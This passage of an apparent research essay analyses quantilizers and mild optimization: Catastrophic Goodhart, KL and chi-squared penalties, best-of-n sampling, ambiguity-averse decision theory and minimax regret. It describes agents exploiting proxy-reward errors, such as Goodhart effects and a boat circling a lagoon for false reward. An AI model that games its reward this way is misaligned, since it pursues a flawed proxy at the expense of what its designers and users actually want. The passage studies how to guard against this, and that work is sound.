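But the bound doesn't make quantilizing useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also studies an agent that takes a random action from those scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. The paper assumes that the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, so the average true utility returns to that of the base distribution and the agent ends up no better or worse than imitation. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential and the true utility has no upper limit, stronger selection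 raises the average true utility without limit.

Independence matters as much as the tails do. In a counterexample from the paper, the true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is also normal, with a larger spread, but it occurs only when the true utility lies between −1 and 1. The error has a light tail and averages zero for every value of the true utility, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling actions with large errors. (The paper gives the average true utility in the limit as 0. With these distributions it is 1, but either way selection soon stops helping.)

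The researchers tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate unusually highly. If a policy used the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence from the original policy would be about 13 nats. These reward models therefore don't seem to allow this kind of failure.

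This evidence is limited because the researchers couldn't search every text, and a light tail for the reward only suggests a light tail for the error. A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but that can distort the task, for example by making a trading agent ignore very large gains and losses. Earlier work found that optimizing small reward models eventually lowers quality. The paper attributes this to errors that depend on the true utility, which a KL penalty may not correct. It concludes that the penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked so far.

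### Chi-squared penalties in training

A limit on the average squared error suits learned rewards because fitting a reward to judgements of the base model's answers can directly reduce this error. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to keep a model from exploiting the remaining errors, and that a chi-squared penalty measures uncertainty better.

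Their method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization, a common way to train a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match another policy depends on that policy's average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². χPO can therefore match any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others badly. The proof assumes that the reward behind people's comparisons is the true one, so it gives no protection against harms that the people comparing answers missed.

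Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the difference between chi-squared and KL to how fast each penalty grows. Both divergences average a function of the log density ratio. For large ratios, this function grows linearly for KL and exponentially for chi-squared, so the chi-squared penalty on rare actions becomes large much sooner. They compared the two penalties in five environments, each at the best strength they found. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Some penalties compare the actions that agents take in each situation, while others compare how often agents reach each situation. For the second kind, the table shows the better of two versions.

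| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on situations | Chi-squared on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
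| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Chi-squared was clearly better than KL only in the grid world. For the language model, its advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty (0.27). In the pandemic and glucose tasks, what the penalty compared mattered more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. Small changes in behaviour gradually led to very different situations in these tasks, and penalties that compared actions gave almost no improvement over the base policy.

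The researchers picked the best strength using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the assumed correlation that gives the best worst-case result. Their newer method is the most direct test of the minimax idea in language-model training, and its worst-case training amounts to a penalty closely related to chi-squared. They trained a language model against a 70-million-parameter proxy and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Their method had a better worst-case return than an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly over the base model.

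Liu and colleagues excluded the most dangerous cases from the worst-case returns and reported how often they occurred. In these cases, the agent reaches situations that the base policy never reaches, where nothing limits the adversary. Agents trained with the earlier chi-squared method sometimes reached these situations, partly because the network that estimates density ratios was undertrained. More training reduced the problem. In two environments the network detected no such situations, but the researchers warn that it may have missed rare ones. A penalty that depends on an estimated density ratio is least reliable for the actions that are most important to prevent. The language-model experiments also treat a larger reward model as the ground truth, so they can't detect a fault that both models share.

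### More samples without stronger selection

In best-of-n, drawing more answers uses more computation and also makes the selection stronger, so a developer who increases n may get worse answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for a reward with a known average squared error ε² under the base model.

The first result is a proof that no method can escape the problem entirely. Suppose a developer wants to match a better policy whose average density ratio is at most C. If C is at least 16, then for any method there is a true reward that fits the assumptions and leaves the method at least ¼ × √C × ε behind such a policy. A 0.01-quantilizer has an average density ratio of 100, so a method meant to match policies this selective can fall short by at least 2.5ε. For a q-quantilizer, C is 1/q, so this bound grows as 1/√q, as does the earlier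 worst-case cost of s/√q.

Best-of-n comes close to this limit if n is right and the largest density ratio of the policy it is compared with is capped. It does worse if only the average density ratio is capped, and it degrades once n is too large. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a method that draws many answers and accepts or rejects them so that the result follows a chi-squared-penalized policy. Additional draws bring the result closer to that policy without changing the strength of selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

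A quantilizer built by sampling also fixes the strength of selection separately from the number of samples. If the agent draws n answers and picks one at random from the best tenth, its density ratio is at most 10 for every n. The improvement comes from this separation, so it doesn't require a chi-squared penalty.

### A limit without a base distribution

The case for mild optimization can also rest on an assumption that doesn't involve γ. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat the proxy and the true reward as directions in a space and measure the angle between them. An angle of zero means the two rank all policies the same way. In 19.3% of their experiments, which covered a wide range of small simulated environments, stronger optimization of the proxy eventually lowered the true reward.

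The researchers use a limit on this angle to derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can start to fall. This rule makes optimization mild by limiting how far training goes, rather than by keeping the agent close to ordinary behaviour. The designer doesn't need a safe base distribution, but she does need a limit on how much the proxy and true reward disagree over everything the agent could do, and good behaviour in familiar situations doesn't establish one.

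### Which assumption the designer can check

The weaker penalties let the agent optimize more, but the stronger assumptions behind them are harder to test. Suppose the worst disaster has a hidden cost of 100, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1, and there are no smaller hidden costs. Since n clean samples limit the disaster rate to about 3/n, the designer can calculate how many she needs for the limits in the uniform case.

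| Limit | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
| average cost at most 0.005 | 60,000 |
| root mean square at most 0.018 | about 90 million |
| exponential limit with τ = 0.1 and k = 0.005 | more than 10⁴³⁰ |
| no cost above 100 | none |

The designer needs no samples to establish the ceiling of 100, because she has assumed it, but under that ceiling the 0.1-quantilizer has a worst expected cost of at least 90. She cannot establish the exponential limit by sampling, since a cost of 100 adds exp(1,000) times its probability to the exponential average. She can still have good reason to use a KL penalty if she knows that errors are small, as she might for the tone of a chatbot's answers. If she fears a rare disaster, using a KL penalty at this strength means assuming that the disaster is practically impossible before the agent has done anything.

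## Whether quantilization is a form of ambiguity aversion

A limit on average hidden cost rules out some cost functions but gives no probabilities for the rest. In Taylor's game, the designer judges each policy by whichever remaining cost function is worst for it. Economists use the same rule to describe people with ambiguity aversion, who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. If a quantilizer is ambiguity averse in this sense, a good argument for ambiguity aversion might also be an argument for quantilizing.

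### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), describes two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour, and the player knows nothing about the mix in the other. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the known urn.

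No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she seems to think the same of black. But the two probabilities have to add up to one, so her choices conflict with Leonard Savage's axioms, the conditions on preference from which he had derived expected utility. Under one of these, the sure-thing principle, a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same.

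Ellsberg was interested in people who kept such preferences after thinking them over. Savage was one of them, according to *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati 2024), a history of the article. But Ellsberg didn't recommend looking only at the worst case. He describes these people as acting as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect it to happen. He thought the minority who preferred the unknown urn were just as reasonable. In an earlier article, he had criticized the minimax rule as too defensive and suitable only for a reluctant duelist who wants to lose as little as possible.

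### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the urn choices by supposing that the player has too little information to settle on one probability. She considers a set of probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. If she thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour from that urn is worth $40 to her, counting utility in dollars. A bet from the known urn is worth $50.

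Their theorem derives this rule from conditions on preference. An act is an option whose result depends on the state of the world, and a constant act has the same result in every state. The conditions are:

- The person can compare any two acts, and her rankings are transitive.
- If she ranks f above g and g above h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
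- Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking (certainty independence).
- If she is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person meets these conditions exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions over states, she ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine the set uniquely.

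Uncertainty aversion and certainty independence distinguish Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory from expected utility. The usual independence axiom requires that mixing two acts with any third act does not change their ranking. They require this only when the third act is constant, because mixing with other acts can hedge against uncertainty.

### Policies as acts

Taylor's game fits this framework. A state is a hidden-cost function c, an act is a policy p, and the payoff is E_p[U − c]. Doing nothing is a constant act because it is worth zero whatever the hidden costs are. The set of priors contains every probability distribution over the cost functions that are never negative and average at most k under γ. A policy's lowest expected payoff over these priors is its guarantee, E_p[U] − kR, and the policy with the best guarantee is a quantilizer.

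In the ten-plan factory with k = 1, the adversary can put a cost of 10 on any one plan. Always running plan 10 guarantees 10 − 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing, so a maxmin designer is indifferent between the two. Now suppose she runs plan 9 with probability one half, and otherwise either runs plan 10 or does nothing. Mixing with plan 10 guarantees 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, while mixing with doing nothing guarantees only 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Her preference for the first mixture violates the usual independence axiom but is consistent with certainty independence. Plan 10 helps in the mixture because the adversary can't put his whole budget on both plans at once.

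The designer's set of priors contains every distribution over the states she considers possible, so she ignores how likely each state is and, given those states, is as ambiguity averse as the theory allows. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) gives two further axioms that single out this extreme case among Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences, and compares it to the worst-case analysis that computer scientists use to choose an algorithm. Someone with such preferences may do nothing useful. *Certified Decisions* (2025) notes that a decision-maker who cares only about worst-case risk and faces enough ambiguity will always take the safe default, as Taylor's agent does when every guarantee is negative.

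A designer can prefer quantilizing to imitation without being ambiguity averse. In the factory, the 0.5-quantilizer gets at least 6 under every permitted cost function, while imitation gets at most 5.5, even with no hidden costs. Quantilizing therefore has a higher expected value than imitation under every prior in the set. But whether it has a higher expected value than always running plan 10 depends on the prior, because plan 10 gets 10 if there are no hidden costs and the quantilizer gets only 8. So the designer needs the maxmin rule, or some other reason, to prefer quantilizing to maximizing.

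### Why fitting the theorem is not a justification

Showing that a quantilizer has a maxmin representation is weak evidence in its favour, because every policy has one. Consider an agent that runs plan 3 with probability 0.3 and plan 7 with probability 0.7, numbers chosen arbitrarily. Let the ambiguity set contain every assignment of true values between −1 and 1 that averages zero under this policy. The agent's expected value is then zero under every assignment in the set. Any other policy has a negative average under at least one of them, so the agent's policy is the only maxmin choice. This construction also meets the condition that hidden costs are never negative, because true values are at most 1 and every proxy score in the factory is at least 1. The same construction works for any policy.

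Taylor's set is more interesting than this one because the designer can describe it before she knows which policy it favours, and can collect evidence about γ and k. But the theorem doesn't help with either, because it derives the set from a person's preferences, whereas the designer starts with the set and wants to know what to prefer. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a reading closer to her situation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. On that reading, their axioms lead to the minimax criterion of Abraham Wald, who thought it reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Even so, a designer who accepts the axioms could act on a smaller set than everything the limit k permits.

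We also can't infer a unique set of priors from a quantilizer's choices. That would require knowing how the decision-maker ranks all acts, and policies are only a small part of these. Suppose a designer enlarges the set to include priors under which the average cost has expected value k but could turn out to be 2k or zero. The guarantees stay the same, because a policy's payoff depends only on the expected cost of each action. A designer with the original set and one with the enlarged set would therefore rank every policy alike, but they could disagree about a bet on whether the average cost exceeds k.

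A quantilizer with a fixed q doesn't even match a fixed k, because the best q for a given k depends on the scale of the scores. It does fit the form of a variational preference, a generalization that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, in which the adversary can choose any prior but incurs a penalty that depends on his choice. Suppose he can choose any non-negative cost function, but must give the agent 1/q for each unit of average cost under γ. He gains without limit if some density ratio exceeds 1/q, and can't gain otherwise. The agent's best reply is to quantilize with that q, whatever the scale of the scores.

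The maxmin rule is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Under the KL penalty, the adversary is also penalized for the costs he chooses. Variational preferences satisfy a weaker form of certainty independence, which Saito (2013) describes in an appendix. This form requires that the ranking of two acts mixed with a constant act not depend on which constant it is, but the ranking may depend on the constant's weight in the mixture.

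### Why the agent randomizes

An agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers to randomize, because the expected utility of a lottery over actions is the average of their expected utilities and so can't exceed the best of them. An agent that believed the cost was the least favourable one, which makes all the accepted actions equally good, would therefore have no reason to copy the proportions of the base distribution.

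A maxmin agent has a reason to choose between equally good actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose two actions share the top score, their base probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and expected cost under the base distribution is again limited to k = 1. An agent that keeps these proportions picks the actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and its worst expected cost is 2 whichever action the adversary targets. If it tossed a fair coin instead, the adversary could put a cost of 10 on the action with the lower base probability, for an expected cost of 5.

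The difference also shows when the scores change. Suppose plan 10's score rises from 10 to 12. An agent that still believes the old least favourable cost, which is 4 for plan 10, will value the plan at 8 and always run it. Always running plan 10 guarantees only 2. The maxmin agent works out a new worst case and draws evenly from plans 7 to 10, which guarantees 6.5. *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity* (2014) makes a similar point about investors. An ambiguity-averse investor behaves like an expected-utility investor with the worst-case belief, but the two can still be distinguished by their demand for assets.

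The benefit of randomizing depends on when the agent evaluates the draw. Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that a coin toss removes the ambiguity in Ellsberg's experiment. A player who bets on red after heads and on black after tails has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to pay more for the known urn. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that this assumes she evaluates the toss separately for each colour of ball. She could equally well evaluate it for each side of the coin. Whichever side lands, she has a bet with unknown odds, so the ambiguity remains.

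In *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Saito (2011) argues that the timing of randomization is crucial. Randomizing after the state is settled can protect the player in every state, but if she randomizes beforehand, she may still face an unknown risk once she has seen the result. Hidden costs are often settled before the draw, as with a worn bearing, but not when a rival can react to it.

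Saito's later model gives the player a number δ between 0 and 1 for how far she believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. The value of a mixture is δ times its guarantee as a mixture, plus 1 − δ times the average guarantee of the options in it. In the factory, the best policies are:

| δ | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plans 7 to 10 or plans 6 to 10, evenly | 6 |
| 0.5 | plans 8 to 10, evenly | 2.33 |
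| 0.25 | plans 9 and 10, evenly | 0.75 |
| 0 | plan 10 only, or nothing | 0 |

An agent with less faith in randomizing is just as afraid of hidden costs, but it spreads its choices less and selects more strongly. If δ is 0, it has no reason not to maximize. In this example, the mildness comes from the belief that randomizing is a hedge, so ambiguity aversion without that belief doesn't support mild optimization.

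Some ambiguity-averse people might even dislike quantilizing. In the model of *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), a person dislikes having more ambiguous events to think about, and randomizing before the state is settled increases their number. A manager like this would rather choose one plan than randomize among five, because randomizing would mean thinking about five unknown costs.

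### After the draw

Even when the costs are settled in advance, the agent must still carry out whatever it draws. Suppose the factory's 0.5-quantilizer draws plan 8. If the agent applies the maxmin rule again, plan 8 could cost 10 and is therefore worth −2, which is worse than doing nothing. The agent could then refuse or draw again. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) describes the same difficulty with Raiffa's coin. An ambiguity-averse player who reconsiders after each toss will always want to toss again, and may finally take a bet that is worse than following the coin.

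The paper adds that the problem disappears if the player can choose, as a single option, to toss the coin and commit to the result. A designer who installs a quantilizer has this option. The program ranks the actions, samples one and executes it without checking whether it still looks attractive. A more capable agent that can revise its plans might reconsider, so the designer would have to prevent that or give it a reason to continue.

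One possible reason is that the draw carries no information about hidden costs. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) discusses a condition by Sophie Bade under which people don't change their beliefs in response to signals unrelated to their environment, such as an independent coin toss. An agent that keeps its original view of the costs has no reason to abandon plan 8. The paper also shows that someone who writes the agent's contract can exploit its ambiguity aversion if the agent has to choose a single action, but not if it can randomize.

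### The dispute over rationality

If ambiguity aversion were irrational, a maxmin representation would count against quantilizing. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding free information.

The quantilizer's draw shows how this happens. Before the draw, the 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 6. If the agent learned the result and could then choose again by the maxmin rule, it would reject plans 6 to 9, and plan 10 would be no better than nothing, so its guarantee would fall to zero. The agent would therefore give up almost 6 units of value to avoid learning which plan it had drawn until it was too late to choose again. An expected-utility agent never loses by receiving free information that it can ignore.

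The 2009 version, *The ambiguity aversion literature*, adds that the theory has no useful account of updating, so its sets of priors aren't beliefs in the sense economists need. It also explains Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit that people misapply. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on an urn with unknown contents may have filled it to his own advantage, so it makes sense to be cautious.

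This explanation bears on hidden costs. If spammers or borrowers are gaming the score, the agent faces a real opponent, and a worst-case calculation is ordinary game theory. If the hidden cost is a worn bearing, nobody is choosing it to hurt the agent. The designer may still expect the highest scores to contain the most error, but an expected-utility designer can make that judgement about probabilities too.

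Nehring (2009), one of their critics, agrees in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that existing theories fail to make Ellsberg's choices rational. He proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choice depends on context in ways that legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

Quantilizers depend on context in this way. If plans 1 to 4 in the factory become unavailable and the remaining six are equally likely, the 0.5-quantilizer stops using plans 6 and 7 and draws only from plans 8 to 10. Removing plans it would never have chosen therefore changes what it does. An expected-utility agent would have no reason to change its choice. On Nehring's view, however, the quantilizer's change could be defended, because the excluded plans were evidence about what counts as ordinary behaviour, and the quantilizer's caution is relative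 to ordinary behaviour.

In *Rejoinder*, their reply to critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledge that Bayesian methods leave open what makes a belief reasonable and how an agent should form one. A designer who has never seen a superhuman plan faces this problem when advised to assign probabilities to its hidden costs.

In a separate objection from philosophy, Elga (2010, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*) argues that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities, because an agent without them can handle a sequence of bets badly. Suppose bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B does the reverse. Taking both wins $5 either way. If the agent thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, each bet alone has a worst expected value of −$5. An agent that considers the bets one at a time rejects both and misses the certain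 gain.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximizing minimum expected utility against this objection. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. In the example, an agent that looks ahead accepts both bets. It foresees that once it holds bet A it will accept bet B, because the pair is worth $5 and bet A alone is worth −$5, so it accepts bet A. The agent has to evaluate its total position instead of each bet alone, just as a quantilizer has to choose among whole policies to keep its factor of 1/q. But the agent's willingness to take bet B depends on whether it holds bet A, which is never true of an expected-utility agent that values money linearly.

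### Consistent updating

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, is an attempt to give maxmin agents a consistent way to learn. It is meant for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Such an agent has a set of partial descriptions and chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

Updating this set after an observation is difficult, because an agent that simply conditions every distribution on what it has seen may abandon its own plan, as the quantilizer does when it reconsiders plan 8. In infra-Bayesianism, each member of the set also has a number. After an observation, the agent adds to this number the utility it would have expected in the cases the observation excludes. It then maximizes the worst total, so the plan that was best beforehand remains best.

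In the factory, the agent that has drawn plan 8 would compare two complete policies. Running whatever it draws guarantees 6. Doing nothing if it draws plan 8, but running any of the other four plans, lowers its average score to 6.4 and leaves its worst expected cost at 2, so this policy guarantees only 4.4. The agent therefore runs plan 8. It takes into account that the cost function that would make plan 8 terrible would also make the other four draws harmless.

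This consistency makes the agent's choice depend on what it would have done after draws that didn't happen. Suppose that it would have done nothing after any other draw. Running plan 8 after drawing it would then guarantee 0.2 × (8 − 10) = −0.4, so the agent should do nothing, even though it has the same options as in the previous case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein similarly object that ambiguity-averse agents are sensitive to irrelevant sunk costs. An agent that ignores the other draws avoids this objection but may abandon its plan. Infra-Bayesianism is a coherent way to avoid the second problem by accepting the first, but it doesn't show that an agent should care only about the worst case, or that its set should be the one defined by γ and k.

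### The designer's uncertainty and the agent's

The designer is uncertain about hidden costs, but these arguments wrongly treat the quantilizer as uncertain about them. A quantilizer needs a ranking of actions, a base distribution and a value of q. It doesn't need beliefs about the cost function c, and it can rank actions by ordinary expected utility.

Ellsberg's urns illustrate how quantilization differs from ambiguity aversion. Suppose a quantilizer's proxy utility is expected winnings, and its model gives red a probability of one half in both urns, so both bets score $50. Under the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a quantilizer chooses among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. If the base distribution is human choices and 80% of people choose the known urn, the quantilizer does so 80% of the time, whatever q is. It looks mildly ambiguity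 averse only because it copies people who are, and it would look ambiguity seeking if it copied people who prefer the unknown urn.

The designer doesn't have to be ambiguity averse either. Suppose she maximizes expected utility in the uniform case and thinks that two cost functions are equally likely. Either every action has a hidden cost of 0.005, or the top thousandth of actions each have a cost of 5 and the rest have none. Both average 0.005 under the base distribution. If she can only set q, the expected true values are:

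| q | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.495 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | −1.50 |

She strictly prefers a quantilizer with q of about 0.07, although she has precise probabilities and no special dislike of unknown odds. This is consistent with the rule that expected-utility agents never need to randomize, because she can choose only q. If she could choose the action herself, she would take one just below the top thousandth every time and expect more than 0.99.

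Real designers often have limits like this. A designer may be unable to inspect the agent's plans one by one, or to write her beliefs about hidden costs in a form a program can use. She might then choose a quantilizer as an engineer chooses a standard safety margin, even if she is not ambiguity averse and would happily bet on an urn with unknown proportions.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't commit a designer to quantilizing either. If she knows a low enough upper bound on the hidden cost of any single action, maximizing gives the better worst-case guarantee, so she should maximize if the worst case is all she cares about.

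## Whether the worst case is the right thing to guard against

The argument for quantilizing also assumes that a designer should judge each policy by its worst case. But the designer could apply other rules to the same set of cost functions, such as minimax regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to Savage's work in 1951. A policy's regret under a cost function is how much less it achieves than the best policy for that cost function. An agent following the rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

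### Two rules for the same cost limit

Suppose an agent must take one of two actions and can't do nothing. Action A has a proxy utility of 1 and a base probability of 0.01. Action B has a proxy utility of 0 and a base probability of 0.99. Hidden costs are never negative and average at most k = 0.02 under the base distribution. The cost of A can therefore be as high as 0.02/0.01 = 2, while the cost of B can't exceed 0.02/0.99, or about 0.0202.

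Let p be the probability that the agent takes A. If p is above 0.01, A has the largest density ratio, 100p, so the worst expected cost is 2p and the guarantee is p − 2p = −p, which falls as p rises. If p is below 0.01, B has the largest ratio, and the guarantee is p − 0.0202(1 − p), which rises with p. The maxmin agent therefore imitates, setting p to 0.01.

Two cost functions matter for minimax regret. If A has no cost and B costs 0.0202, A is better by 1.0202. The agent loses that amount whenever it takes B, so if it takes A with probability p, its expected regret is 1.0202(1 − p). If A costs 2, A is worth −1 and B is worth 0, so the expected regret is p. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1.0202/2.0202, or about 0.505.

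| Probability of A | Rule that chooses it | Value with no hidden costs | Guaranteed value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | maxmin | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.505 | minimax regret | 0.505 | −0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | maximizing the proxy | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Minimax regret makes A about 50 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. By that standard, imitation is slightly worse than always taking A. A designer who maximizes expected utility would take A every time, unless she expected its hidden cost to exceed B's by more than 1. The cost limit is the same in all three cases, so the limit alone doesn't imply that the agent should optimize mildly.

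The two rules often agree when the agent has good substitutes for its best action. Suppose A has two equally likely versions whose hidden costs can differ, and the adversary puts a cost of 4 on only one of them. An agent that splits p evenly between the versions has an expected hidden cost of 2p, while the best policy takes the other version and gets a value of 1. The regret is 1 − p + 2p = 1 + p, so minimax regret now also gives p = 0.01. In the uniform case, where the agent has very many actions with scores near 1, the adversary can't make them all bad, so the best available value stays at about 1 and both rules give the 0.1-quantilizer. In the ten-plan factory, one of the policies with the smallest maximum regret runs plan 10 with probability 0.325 and plans 7, 8 and 9 with probability 0.225 each, which is close to the quantilizer's even draw from the same four plans.

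Quantilizing therefore doesn't always depend on the maxmin rule. But minimax regret is sensitive to how the designer lists the actions, since splitting A in two cut the probability of taking it from 50.5% to 1%. The maxmin agent takes A 1% of the time with either list.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend minimax regret for a related safety problem. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. They prove that training for high expected value can leave this mistake in place if mazes that reveal it are rare enough. Training for low maximum regret doesn't allow this, because an adversary will pick those mazes. They also show that guarding against the lowest value can fail if some situations have low value under any policy, because an adversary minimizing value can keep choosing those situations,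 where better behaviour makes little difference.

The two-action example has the same feature. The maxmin agent prepares for the case where A costs 2 and the best possible payoff is 0, and it gives up almost all of the payoff in the case where 1 is available. However, the mouse's trainers have a reliable reward in the mazes where the two goals differ. A designer who faces hidden costs has no such reward, so she can't use training to remove the regret.

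### The case for the maxmin rule

Regret counts a missed gain of 1 the same as a loss of 1. But if A might close the factory for good, while B only forgoes a year's profit, A is worse because the owner can try again after B. The designer could count a permanent loss as a larger cost, since she already had to put hidden costs on the same scale as the proxy utility when she set k. However, she is most likely to get the scale wrong for losses that nobody has experienced, and after a mistake that allows a second attempt, she can also correct the scale.

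The designer may also have no credible probabilities for the costs. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* shows that a Bayesian agent's regret can then approach the maximum. The agent knows that a few states may display a false reward, and it maximizes expected true reward. Once it has seen every state, it settles on the one with the highest expected true reward. But another possible world would produce the same observations and give that state the lowest true reward. The agent can't tell these worlds apart however long it observes, and its regret is near the maximum if it is in the second. The proof covers almost every prior for which a single state ends up with the highest expected true reward.

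This result depends on judging the Bayesian agent by the world where it does worst. A designer who trusts her prior will reply that the agent does as well as possible on average. The theorem is a reason for caution only if she doubts the prior and knows that further observation won't correct it.

Perhaps the best reason to expect bad cases is that the search itself finds the proxy's errors. Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on certain others. Programmers shuffle the list first when they can't assume its order is random. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples of faulty rewards, such as the boat that circles a lagoon, the states with false rewards are exactly the ones the agent prefers. This would be very unlikely if the errors fell at random.

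Picking the option with the highest estimate tends to favor overestimated options, even if no one places the errors there. In an illustration from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much.

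### The case against it

In the same illustration, increasing the number of options from three to 1,000 raises the expected disappointment from 0.85 to about 3.24, less than fourfold. The worst-case cost of best-of-n sampling rises 333-fold, because it is proportional to n. An ordinary search selects for errors that already exist, but it doesn't concentrate the whole cost budget on the agent's choice the way an adversary would.

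A maxmin agent also acts on the least favourable costs, which a designer who has measured only an average has no reason to expect. In the two-action example, these costs are 1.01 for A and 0.01 for B, which makes both actions worth −0.01. Suppose the designer instead believes there is a 10% chance that A costs 2, and that otherwise neither action has a hidden cost. Always taking A then has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.008 for the maxmin policy. The maxmin agent gives up 99% of the value she expects from A to avoid an outcome she considers unlikely.

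Small errors in k can also have large effects. If k is 0.009, A costs at most 0.9 and is always worth more than B, so both agents take it every time. If k is 0.011, A could cost 1.1, so the maxmin agent takes it only 1% of the time, while the minimax-regret agent takes it 91% of the time. A designer would need many thousands of samples to tell these two values of k apart, and she couldn't do it at all for harms that the samples miss.

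These objections matter more when the guarantee gives up more utility. In the uniform case, the 0.1-quantilizer gives up only 0.05 if there are no hidden costs. A designer could accept that loss even if she thought the worst case very unlikely. In the two-action example, the loss is 0.99. The maxmin rule is therefore easiest to defend where many ordinary actions are nearly as good as the best one.

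### When good states outnumber false ones

Everitt and colleagues give a separate argument for quantilizing, based on the number of states with false rewards rather than the size of hidden costs. It assumes that at most m of N states display a false reward, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. High rewards must also be common, meaning that for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states therefore have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

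The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those that display at least δ, and stays in it. About (1 − δ)N or more states qualify. In the worst case, m of them are worth nothing and the rest are worth exactly δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ × [1 − m/((1 − δ)N)].

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². The best possible reward is 1, which gives a long-run regret per step of at most

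1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

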